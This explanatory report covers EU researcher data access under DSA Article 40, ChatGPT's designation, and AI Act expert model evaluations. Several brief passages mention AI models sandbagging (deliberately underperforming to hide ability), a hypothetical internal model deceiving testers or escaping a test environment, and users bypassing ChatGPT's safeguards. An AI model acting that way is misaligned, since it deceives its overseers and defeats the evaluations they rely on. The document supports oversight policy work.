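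Of these, 103 planned to apply within a year. Together they expected to file 602 applications, 448 of them in the first six months. Coordinators received 49 applications from around the world in nearly seven months, about a ninth of what these 103 alone had planned for the first six.

The survey was never a reliable forecast, and Coimisiún na Meán called its figures on demand indicative. People who answer a questionnaire about data access are keener on it than most, and saying they will apply doesn't commit them to doing so. But enthusiasm alone can't explain so large a gap. Respondents had also named the obstacles they expected: 58 per cent mentioned funding, 47 per cent the application process and 45 per cent the compliance requirements.

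Twenty-seven of them had already used a platform's own access programme. Two got all the data they asked for, 16 got part of it, and nine got none of it.

The answers also suggest a mismatch between the data researchers want and how they hope to receive them. More than half expected to ask for records on individual users, in anonymous or pseudonymised form, and 55 per cent wanted data on how a platform's systems or governance work. Yet two thirds thought an API would suit their research, and 43 per cent thought a shared folder would. Only a third expected to use a secure environment run by the platform, and only a third expected to use one run by somebody else. A coordinator that takes confidentiality seriously will often have to tell applicants that they can't get such data through an API or a shared folder, but only 39 per cent of respondents had access to a secure environment.

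### Where the time goes

Weller describes the coordinators as major gatekeepers who read applications very closely and go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they consider approval. Each round takes time on both sides, but it also gives researchers a chance to improve a weak application, which a quick refusal would not.

The platforms' data catalogues haven't helped much. Weller finds them underdeveloped and superficial, and GESIS planned to launch a monitor to compare them. Until the catalogues improve, applicants have to guess what a company records. Goanta's team failed on the necessity condition even though the Commission itself was investigating the same subject.

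According to Weller, applicants also have to adhere to ISO 27001 and 27002, the international standards for managing information security. A researcher can't meet these standards alone, because someone at the university has to document who can open which systems. If two universities take part, they may need a contract on who is liable for a leak.

Researchers must apply separately for each platform, which multiplies this work. The 103 survey respondents who planned to apply expected to file nearly six applications each, some for other projects and some to get another company's data on the same question. A team comparing how five platforms treat election posts has to justify five data requests, and can't be sure that all the data will arrive before its funding ends.

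Many teams don't have that funding. Only 16 per cent of respondents had all the money for their planned research, and 21 per cent had none. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) describes a vicious circle in which funders favour researchers who already have data, while researchers without funding lack the time and legal support to get it. Early-career researchers are affected most. The system may therefore unintentionally favour large, well-staffed universities.

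Most of the work falls to Coimisiún na Meán, the regulator in Dublin, which at the time of the survey was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, including the seven that researchers most wanted to study. It built a dedicated team staffed with academics. Coordinators in researchers' home countries take on some of the work by making initial assessments, since a Dutch authority can more easily judge whether a Dutch institute counts as a research organisation. But the Dublin regulator still makes the final decision, and Goanta's team was unsuccessful even though it applied through the Dutch authority.

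Goanta and Iamnitchi worry that poor applications lengthen the queue for everyone, and ask colleagues not to apply unprepared. The advice is considerate, but if too many researchers follow it, the regulator will see few applications and learn slowly.

### What the pilots had predicted

Two pilot projects had already pointed to these difficulties. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network that studies disinformation, began the first in October 2023, before the detailed rules existed. EDMO (2024) concluded that everybody involved would face a significant learning curve, and that an independent body between researchers and coordinators could make vetting much faster. The final rules did not create such a body.

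The second pilot lasted 18 months and had the support of the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. It brought researchers together with national coordinators and the Commission department responsible for the DSA. Some researchers also attended a roundtable with major platforms. They discussed how the procedure should work and presented recommendations in October 2025, just before the portal opened. Pierri and colleagues drew their conclusions from this experience.

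They predicted that the first requests would be slow because the parties would misunderstand one another. Researchers think about methods and academic independence, while regulators and university data protection officers think about liability and may impose restrictions that the research doesn't need. Two members of Goanta's team had taken part in the pilot and were confident afterwards that they understood the procedure, but they failed most of its conditions.

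Pierri and colleagues' main practical proposal from the pilot was that the authorities sort datasets by sensitivity and offer standard agreements and safeguards for each level through the portal. Applicants could then choose an existing data category and set of terms instead of devising their own. Pierri and colleagues also ask for dedicated funding, and for joint training of coordinators and university data protection officers.

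### Can researchers keep the data safe?

From the start, the platforms objected that their data were highly sensitive and that researchers would handle them carelessly, and they wanted researchers held accountable for any mishandling. According to Bruns's notes, Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data.

That answer works well for posts and audience data, which companies already share under commercial contracts, but less well for the results of internal experiments or the guidelines moderators follow, which platforms don't usually sell. Facebook also had some reason to be cautious after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app. The survey gives each side some support. Nearly four in five respondents could consult a data protection officer, and 57 per cent said they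 knew the GDPR very well, but a third lacked infrastructure or legal support.

In meetings with the researchers, some platforms suggested an alternative in which researchers would state their hypotheses and the company would test them on its own data. That would remove the risk of a leak, but the company would control the evidence about itself. Pierri and colleagues reject the idea, pointing to a joint study of the 2020 US election in which Meta had not disclosed temporary changes to its algorithms.

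No vetted researcher has received internal data yet, so none has leaked any. Close vetting is at least a response to the platforms' argument about leaks. The Irish regulator refused a team of university scientists partly because they had not proved they could keep the data secure.

### Enforcement on public data

The Commission is responsible for making platforms comply with vetted access, but a platform cannot refuse data until a coordinator demands it. Enforcement on researcher access has therefore concerned public data, where platforms decide on applications themselves.

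Approval rates differ greatly between companies. Bruns reports that X rejects about three quarters of the applications it gets, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. For *Post-Post-API Age*, Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected 180 survey responses and interviewed 19 researchers about these programmes. Most of those who had applied had been rejected or heard nothing. Even some who got access found the interfaces clumsy or unusable, or didn't find the data they needed.

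On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the DSA (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that X's paid blue checkmarks deceived users, that its archive of advertisements was unreliable and opaque, and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains that researchers could no longer collect data independently and that X's own application procedure was full of obstacles.

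The Commission gave X 90 working days, ending in April 2026, to submit an action plan to fix its breaches of the rules on advertising and researcher access. About €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers, so other platforms now have some idea of what the same conduct could cost them. The maximum fine under the Act is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Other companies are at earlier stages of enforcement or have settled. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had also made public data too difficult for researchers to obtain. A company can read the Commission's file and reply to such findings before the Commission decides. When the Commission listed its enforcement actions on researcher access in May 2026, the only fine it mentioned was the one against X.

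The European Commission has since taken other steps against Meta that do not concern researchers. Its *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* covers reporting tools and complaints, and its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, covers scam advertisements.

AliExpress, the Chinese shopping site, settled by offering commitments that included better access to public data for researchers. The Commission made these commitments binding in June 2025. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that a company that settles this way before a final decision avoids a fine. For researchers, a settlement can be the better result because the company must change its practice without first going through a dispute over its past conduct.

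The X decision makes the threat of enforcement credible, but enforcing vetted access would still be slow. If a platform ignored its first reasoned request, the Commission would have to open a case, hear the company and reach a decision, while the researchers' funding ran down.

### Lawsuits and American pressure

Researchers have tried going to court themselves. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit that monitors elections, sued X for public data on Germany's federal election of February 2025. A Berlin court ordered X to provide the data before the vote, and X challenged the order. A court that can act within days would suit research on an election far better than a Commission investigation. But Peers writes that the case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA against a platform. Democracy Reporting International's paper *Access Granted* calls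 the platforms' handling of public data inconsistent and often arbitrary, and asks the Commission for clear guidance.

Companies have mostly gone to court over designation, the Commission decision that brings a service under the strictest rules. Zalando and Amazon both lost in the EU's General Court and have appealed to the Court of Justice. Stripchat, a porn site, lost in October 2026. Article 40 requires only designated services to give vetted researchers access to data, so if Zalando wins its appeal, researchers will lose their claim to the data listed in one of the best catalogues any company has published.

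A platform could also challenge a reasoned request directly. The DSA gives it no express right of appeal, but Matheson believes that a company could use the appeal routes in Ireland's Broadcasting Act if it thinks a researcher is entitled to no data. The time limits are short, so the company might have to sue as soon as the request arrives, before asking for amendments or mediation. Matheson expects case law to develop quickly once requests begin.

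According to Pierri and colleagues, representatives of some platforms also alluded to legal action against researchers in meetings about Article 40. X had already sued a group that published research on hate speech on its platform, and lost in 2024. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can ruin a researcher whose university has a small legal office. In the Irish survey, 43 per cent of respondents named legal, personal or safety repercussions of studying the platforms as a barrier.

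The political objections come mainly from the United States. Pierri and colleagues describe campaigns, some by the platforms' owners, that present the DSA as censorship and threaten tariffs as leverage in trade negotiations. They see the platforms as increasingly aligned with the US government, which has cut funding for research in this field. They also report that political pressure and legal costs have closed entire research labs.

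The censorship charge doesn't fit Article 40 well, because giving a researcher data doesn't remove anyone's post. Critics aim the charge at the DSA as a whole, though, and vetted access depends on the rest of the law, including the power to fine. American critics can point out that the first company fined was American. But Peers counts nearly half of the companies with designated services as non-American. In the cases covered here, the Commission has acted on four companies' handling of public data, and two of those companies are American and two are Chinese or Chinese-founded.

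### How to read a year without approvals

Zero approvals in almost eleven months could mean that the applications were poor, that the authorities were slow, or that the conditions are too strict for ordinary university research. Goanta's case contains some evidence of both a flawed application and overly strict conditions. The application included a certificate in the wrong language, which is easy to fix. It also had a security plan that satisfies research funders but not the regulator. That is much harder to fix, and many other teams will have the same kind of plan.

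Coordinators could settle much of this by publishing how many applications they have refused, extended or sent back, and which conditions the applicants failed. If most failed on paperwork, guidance and better support from universities should help more applications succeed in the second year. If competent teams keep failing to show that the data they request is necessary for their research, the problem is that they must describe data they can't see, and more guidance won't solve it.

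The later half of the procedure also went untested in the first year. No platform has had to argue that a dataset is too secret to share, and no mediator has heard such a dispute. Neither opponents nor supporters of vetted access can yet cite a relevant case, whether a damaging leak or a trade secret that a researcher handled safely. These untested steps matter most to anyone who wants to copy the scheme in an industry with more dangerous secrets.

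It is also too early to judge what the research is worth. Goanta and Iamnitchi raise a doubt that will remain after the delays end. Researchers want data mainly to publish, but vetted researchers can't show their data to a journal's reviewers, and some findings may be too sensitive for an ordinary paper. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest new forms of peer review, and wonder whether some of this work would look more like a forensic investigation than academic research. Universities reward publications, so a scholar could spend a year getting access and gain little for her career. They still think the effort is worthwhile.

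## What researchers can ask of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. This made OpenAI the first company to come under Article 40 because of a chatbot. Google and Meta also develop AI models, but Article 40 applies to them because of their search engine and social networks.

OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU for the six months to March 2026 (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026), more than three times the threshold of 45 million. The Commission published this figure without endorsing OpenAI's method of counting (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026). OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million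 for the six months to 30 September. According to PYMNTS, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company's published figures count only use of ChatGPT's search feature.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. EU legislators had already accepted this idea in Recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer.

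The European Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI and the other companies four months from notification before their new duties begin, "i.e. by January 2027". Four months from 31 August is the end of December, the date given in The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) and Stanciuc both gave the end of November, which is a month too early.

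OpenAI's EU company is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, will decide on access to OpenAI's data. A team that applied on Monday 4 January 2027 could expect a decision in late April or early May if the regulator met its deadline of 80 working days. The team would have to write its application without seeing OpenAI's risk assessment. Companies publish their assessments only after their yearly audit, so OpenAI's first will probably not appear until 2028.

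Access to internal data matters more for ChatGPT than for a social network, because very little of ChatGPT's content is public. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) describes two partial exceptions: users can publish custom versions of the chatbot in a searchable directory, and they can share a conversation through a link. But the service has no public feed of conversations, so researchers who want to study its responses to other people usually have to get the data from OpenAI.

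### Does the designation cover the chat?

Vetted researchers can study systemic risks, which under Article 34 must stem from the designated service, its "related systems" or the way people use it. If the chat function and the model behind it count as related systems of the search engine, researchers can ask about most of the tests OpenAI runs on ChatGPT. Otherwise, they can ask about little more than web search.

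MLex reported in February 2026, before the designation, that a cross-party group of Members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether splitting them would leave gaps. The Commission's announcement does not settle this. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini notes that only the search feature passed the user threshold, but the Commission designated "ChatGPT". In early September the Commission had not yet published the decision itself, so lawyers were working from a press release.

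Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, see a case for treating the chat function as a related system in its own right. If that argument fails, they would rely on the search function. The model's design, from its training data to the ranking of its output, affects the quality and reliability of the information people get from a search. OpenAI would then have to examine the model as part of how the search engine works, even if ordinary conversation fell outside the law.

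The narrower reading limits the designation to retrieval. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a local election, where the DSA should cover a request to name the candidates but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT under the DSA*, argued before the designation that only some features of ChatGPT are strictly search. He wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from tools that give elaborate answers, even when those answers start with a search.

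Earlier designations give the narrower reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine themselves mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging service. OpenAI could argue that a private conversation with ChatGPT resembles a private message. But Snapchat's messages pass between people, while the same ChatGPT model can write both an answer that uses search and the next conversational reply.

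Search and chat are also hard to separate in practice. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) explains that users no longer have to choose a search mode, because ChatGPT decides when a question needs the live web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46 per cent of queries. Under a strict version of the narrower reading, a conversation would move in and out of the DSA's scope several times in a few minutes, depending on choices that only OpenAI can see.

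Lorente and Gardhouse go further than Vermeulen and Lemoine, arguing that ChatGPT works like a search engine even without web access. A model trained on much of the internet can answer the same questions from its training, and they think the law should be applied according to the service people receive, not the technique used to provide it. This argument is harder to win because the law refers to searching websites, which a model doesn't do when it answers from its training alone.

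The European Commission has left room for a broad reading of its powers. In its press release, it claims powers to investigate "the functionalities behind these services and, where applicable, any related system". The words "where applicable" avoid committing it to any particular system. The legislators were clearer about AI models, writing in Recital 118 of the AI Act that those embedded in a designated platform or search engine are subject to the DSA's risk-management rules. They also recognised that such models may pose serious risks that the DSA does not cover.

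The model is therefore easier to bring under the DSA than users' conversations with it, because it writes the search answers and so is part of how the designated service works. Until the Commission or a court decides, it will remain uncertain whether OpenAI must also account for what happens when someone talks to ChatGPT for hours without a search.

The three hypothetical requests below show how much depends on this. Each comes from a university team that has met the vetting conditions on independence, funding and data security.

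### Logs of how ChatGPT chooses news sources

Media researchers in Warsaw want to know whether ChatGPT favours a few large publishers during an election campaign. They ask for records of 50,000 news queries in Polish. For each query, they want to know which pages ChatGPT fetched, which it cited and whether the user clicked a link. They ask OpenAI to replace the text of each query with a topic label.

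The request concerns media pluralism, which Article 34(1)(b) names as part of the risk to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. The data come from the search function, so the request falls within the DSA on either reading.

Researchers can't answer their question from existing figures. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT sent users to news sites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million the previous year. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites research, circulated by a publishers' association, which found that people click through from chatbots 95.7 per cent less often than from traditional search. Publishers could be gaining visitors from ChatGPT while losing many more who read a summary instead. To find out, the researchers need to know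 how often ChatGPT draws on a newspaper for an answer and the user doesn't click through to it.

Researchers could enter test questions themselves and record the sources ChatGPT cites, so Coimisiún na Meán would ask why that isn't enough. Test questions don't show which pages ChatGPT fetched and discarded, what real users ask or where they click. ChatGPT can also tailor its answers using stored information about a user, so a new test account may get different sources from a regular user.

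OpenAI uses outside search providers and may not know why one of them put a particular page first, which would be a valid ground for amending the data request. It also takes content directly from partners and could claim that the terms of those deals are confidential. But researchers could check whether ChatGPT cites partners more often without seeing the contracts, if the data included a column marking which sites have a deal.

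OpenAI might also have deleted the records. It keeps temporary chats for 30 days, according to Lorente and Gardhouse, and doesn't have to recreate deleted data. The team would do better to apply before the campaign and ask for records covering a future period, although the delegated act has no explicit rule on whether a company must preserve data while an application is pending.

A well-prepared application is likely to lead to a reasoned request, because the data this team wants are similar to the viewing histories among the Commission's examples. The delay could still be long. AlgorithmWatch had only applied for vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, although Vermeulen and Lemoine describe it as already using that access. PPC Land reports that applicants had withdrawn six of the eight applications that Germany's national coordinator received by the end of 2025.

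### Results of tests of the self-harm safeguards

A psychiatry department in Copenhagen wants to know whether ChatGPT responds safely to people who mention suicide. It asks for the results of OpenAI's own tests over one year, broken down by model version, language, conversation length and whether the account belonged to a minor. It also asks for 500 test transcripts, including every reply that OpenAI's graders marked unsafe.

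The request concerns two risks in Article 34(1)(d), harm to minors and serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. It would also help researchers judge whether a company's remedies work, which is the other purpose of vetted access. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation that reported ChatGPT had reinforced a vulnerable man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. The Next Web mentions a California lawsuit by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine over the use of a chatbot as a companion.

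The psychiatrists could write their own test conversations, but they couldn't run them on versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has withdrawn, or learn what failure rate OpenAI had considered acceptable. If the company found that unsafe replies rose from 1 per cent in short conversations to 6 per cent after two hours, an outsider would need many long conversations to detect the same pattern. The team can therefore make a good case that it needs the results. The transcripts are harder to justify, and the team would have to explain that it wants to check whether OpenAI's graders and the team's clinicians agree on what is unsafe.

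OpenAI's best objection is that this concerns conversation, not search. Christel Schaldemose, one of the Parliament's main negotiators on the DSA, told Politico that the law's strongest duties do not cover risks from the chatbot itself. She mentioned emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design, according to The Next Web. She wants strict rules for chatbots, which makes her doubts about the law's reach somewhat more credible.

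Others read the designation more broadly. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require safeguards for mental well-being in the app itself, including emergency measures when a user is in immediate danger. The Commission's announcement lists users' physical and mental well-being among the risks that the newly designated services must assess. The Commission has already treated design as a source of harm in its preliminary findings on addictive features at Instagram and Facebook.

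The team can divide its request so that less of it depends on this dispute. Someone who asks ChatGPT where to find information on methods of suicide is using it as a search engine, whether or not the model searches the web. There is therefore a strong case that tests of such questions fall under the DSA, even on the narrower reading. The case is not as strong for tests of whether a lonely teenager becomes dependent on ChatGPT over several months, so the team should list those separately. Coimisiún na Meán could then approve the search tests without ruling on the dependence tests.

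OpenAI could also object that transcripts of failed tests show how to get around its safeguards, which is a legitimate ground under Article 40(5) because it concerns the security of the service. This risk is a reason to keep the transcripts in a secure processing environment, and perhaps to withhold a few that reveal a general technique, but it doesn't justify withholding the scores. The files should raise few privacy problems if OpenAI used invented users, but if it used real conversations with people in distress, the coordinator would have good reason to insist on much stricter terms.

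Coimisiún na Meán would probably approve the part of the psychiatrists' request that covers search-like questions. The rest has about an even chance, depending on how the Commission defines the service. OpenAI would struggle to argue that safety test results are the wrong kind of data, because the Commission's examples of data researchers can request include A/B tests. However, OpenAI doesn't have to run new tests, so if it never tested long conversations in Danish, the psychiatrists can learn only that no such tests exist.

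### An unredacted biological-risk evaluation

Biosecurity researchers in Stockholm ask for the full evaluation of whether the model behind ChatGPT could help someone make a biological weapon. They want the test tasks, the transcripts of runs with the safeguards off, the comparison with human experts, and the internal memo in which OpenAI judged the risk acceptable.

The subject fits the DSA because Article 34 covers public security and public health. Lorente and Gardhouse list instructions for building weapons and help with designing biological threats among ChatGPT's systemic risks. They note that users have repeatedly bypassed its safeguards. If an EU resident could get such help from ChatGPT, the risk would stem from the designated service.

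But much of this evaluation tests the model with its safeguards off, a version that ordinary users can't reach, while the DSA is concerned with what the service does in the EU. The researchers would answer that nobody can judge a safeguard without knowing what the model could do without it. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of dangerous requests may be adequate for a model that offers little more than a textbook, and inadequate for one that can guide a novice through the work. That is a good argument for access to the unsafeguarded scores, but it does little to justify access to the tasks and transcripts, which contain the most hazardous information.

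The team would struggle to show that it needs the full file. Coimisiún na Meán would ask why the team can't judge the safeguards from scores, a description of the method and the results of tests on the finished product. The team could correctly reply that weak prompting by the testers could make a dangerous model look harmless, but a media regulator is poorly placed to decide whether checking this is worth the risk of a leak.

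OpenAI would argue that the model's raw capabilities are not a related system of a search engine, and that they fall under a separate EU law, the AI Act, which gives the Commission powers to examine models for these risks. It could also quote the AI Act's recital on embedded models, according to which the DSA won't cover everything, and add that a risk evaluation is a report, not "data", and that the test methods are trade secrets.

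OpenAI would find it harder to object that the tasks and transcripts are dangerous to release, because public security is not a ground for objecting under Article 40(5). It would have to argue instead that they are confidential information. The coordinator could still refuse the request if it found that no university system is secure enough to hold them, since ending a researcher's access after a leak would be too late.

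A reasoned request for the complete evaluation is therefore very unlikely. A smaller request might succeed, such as one for the share of dangerous biology questions that got past ChatGPT's safeguards in each month's tests, without the text of any questions or answers. Researchers could use those figures to check a public claim that the safeguards were improving, but not to check OpenAI's judgement that the model was safe enough to release.

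### Where the DSA stops

The DSA already covers some assessment data, mainly test results and logs that show how a designated product affects its users. Coverage depends on the size of the product's audience, not on what the model can do. A team comparing the self-harm safeguards of five chatbots could apply for ChatGPT's results, but not for those of a chatbot that the Commission hasn't designated. One of the best-known lawsuits over a child's suicide concerns Character.AI, which was not designated when the 14-year-old died.

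Some AI systems come under the DSA through the service that contains them. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that large AI models could be covered in this way. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the Grok chatbot on X. Google's AI Overviews are similarly part of Google Search. But when OpenAI sells the model behind ChatGPT to a bank or a software company, the customer's product is not part of ChatGPT, so vetted researchers are not entitled to data about that product unless it is part of another designated service.

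Another limit is that vetted researchers get access too late to help prevent a mistaken release. According to PPC Land, a designated company must assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. If OpenAI plans to put a much more capable model into ChatGPT, it may therefore have to write an assessment before releasing it. But the new model isn't part of the service until launch, and even a successful application for access takes months. A researcher could later request the tests behind the assessment and find out that the release was a mistake.

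The DSA doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Such a model has no public users in the EU and isn't part of a designated service, even if it writes the company's code or helps train the next version of ChatGPT. If it deceived its testers or broke out of a test environment, the records would be some of the company's most important safety evidence. But a vetted researcher could request them only by showing that the incident affected ChatGPT itself, for example because the released model had the same fault.

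These limits exclude many of the dangers that AI developers' most serious tests are designed to detect. According to The Next Web, EU guidance on the most capable models singles out the risks of nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complains that this guidance neglects fundamental rights, which the DSA protects. Researchers have a right to apply for internal data under the DSA, but the AI Act, which deals more directly with catastrophic risks, gives them no such right.

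## How the EU AI Act lets appointed experts examine models

Under the AI Act, outside experts can examine models in more depth than vetted researchers could under the DSA. But the European Commission appoints these experts and sets their task, so academics can only offer their services.

### When the AI Office can examine a model

Article 92, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer is complying with the law, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

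CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argues that access to a model should be a last resort. That is a fair reading of the rule on compliance checks. But the rule on systemic risks has no such condition, so the office can examine a model without trying other means first if it thinks the risk warrants it.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access to the model through a software interface (API) or other technical means, including source code. It must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline for the demand, and the fines for refusing. Before demanding access, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards.

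The AI Office might doubt the invented developer's report that its model fetched the hidden file from 18 of 40 networks. The office could request all 400 transcripts and find that the testers had given the model poor instructions. But the transcripts would not show what the model could do with better instructions, so the office would have to appoint a security specialist to run the exercise again. If she got the model to fetch 27 files, it would have beaten the human professionals, who fetched 25.

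### The scientific panel and its warnings

Article 68 creates a scientific panel to advise the AI Office and support enforcement. Members must have relevant expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the first 60 members on 1 June. Most are academics, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is the panel's chair.

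The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. During their two-year terms, panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could compromise their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein.

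Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is capable enough to come under the systemic-risk rules. A majority of the panel, 31 of its 60 members, must support the alert. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert must give the relevant facts and a justification, and can lead to information requests, an evaluation or demands for changes. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to take any of these steps or close the alert without acting.

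Panel members can also ask to see a developer's confidential records. The member leading a task, the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel. She must show that the task requires the records and that she is requesting no more than she needs. The AI Office weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets, normally within two weeks. If it agrees, the Commission can demand the records. Only the rapporteur and the colleagues assigned to the task (normally two) may read them, through a secure system and for a limited time.

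Like Article 40 of the DSA, this procedure includes a stated purpose, a necessity test and a confidentiality plan. But only 60 people can use it, and only for the panel's tasks.

Other researchers can try to persuade panel members that a model deserves an alert. Members may prepare alerts on their own initiative, and if three of them ask, the chair can arrange a public-interest hearing with outside witnesses. The secretariat publishes the hearing's conclusions. A biologist with worrying results from a released model could get the panel's attention this way, but she wouldn't see any records the panel obtained as a result.

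### What a developer may have to open up

The Commission published draft rules for these evaluations on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. It adopted the final version on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. The rules took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The regulation lists the kinds of access the Commission may demand. With an API, an expert can send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does. Internal access could include tools and versions that only staff use. Source code shows how the software around the model works. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and an expert who has them can study its internal activity or train it further. The Commission can also demand access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability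 to inspect and modify the system's state while the model runs.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, the Future of Life Institute's response to the draft, Uuk (2026) supports this broad list. He cites METR's warning that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model could not reliably detect "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly. An expert who sees only a model's answers may be unable to tell whether it can't do a task or is hiding its ability.

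BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the Commission to remove source code and weights from the list. It argues that anyone who gets hold of the weights can adapt the model for other uses, and cites a RAND report listing 38 ways to attack them. BSA would prefer controlled API access or a secure environment that leaves the weights in the developer's custody. The risk of theft is real, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to send the Commission a copy of the weights. The Commission sets the conditions in each decision, so it could have the expert work on the developer's machines.

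Both trade groups also objected to the Commission's power to have a developer stop logging what evaluators do. CCIA Europe said developers need logs to meet the AI Act's own cybersecurity requirements. BSA said that without logs a developer can't check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose, and proposed a logging protocol agreed by both sides. Uuk defends the power because a developer that could watch the tests might adjust the model's behaviour to suit them. The Commission kept the power but limited it to what is necessary to protect the evaluation, and the DSA has no equivalent protection for vetted researchers.

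The table compares the draft with the final text. The draft's terms come from PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) and from the responses to the consultation.

| Subject | March draft | Adopted in July |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on access | No explicit link to the purpose of the evaluation | Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" |
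| Access that the developer's staff have | Included in the list | Included, and the Commission may go beyond it |
| Logs of the evaluators' work | Developer may have to disable and remove them | Developer may have to disable them |
| Expert's contracts with developers | Commission considers the previous 12 months | Commission considers at least the previous 12 months |
| Expert's declaration of interests | Not required | Required |
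| Developer's concerns about an expert | No formal procedure | Developer may submit reasoned observations |
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The companies got some procedural improvements, including an extra week to respond, though CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks in total. The Commission did not narrow the types of access it can demand. BSA wanted the structured dialogue to be compulsory before any demand for access, but the Commission left it optional.

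### How the Commission chooses its experts

Experts can answer a public call for expressions of interest, and the Commission may build a standing list from the responses. It can pick people from that list without a further competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through the EU's ordinary procurement rules. For an academic who wants to examine a model, joining the list is the most realistic option. She has to wait for the Commission to select her, and it decides which model and question she works on.

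When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with an AI provider. It must also consider recent contracts with any provider and earlier appointments as an evaluator. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security, and the Commission can dismiss an expert who does not.

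CCIA Europe wanted developers to have a right to object to an expert, since they may know about ties to competitors or past lawsuits that the Commission has missed. Developers can now only submit observations, and the Commission may dismiss an expert because of them only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. CCIA Europe also thinks that panel members shouldn't evaluate models, because the same people may have issued alerts about them. The Commission kept the option, but under the panel's rules it must take a member off any panel task that their appointment as an evaluator could bias.

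Uuk worries, by contrast, that experts may be too close to the industry. He points out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for a drug company in the previous three years, and that the draft left out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards. But he recognises that few people are qualified to test these models and that many of them work for developers. He therefore proposes ignoring past ties until August 2028, and afterwards excluding anyone who had a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. In both periods, experts would have to wait a year after an evaluation before taking a job with a developer.

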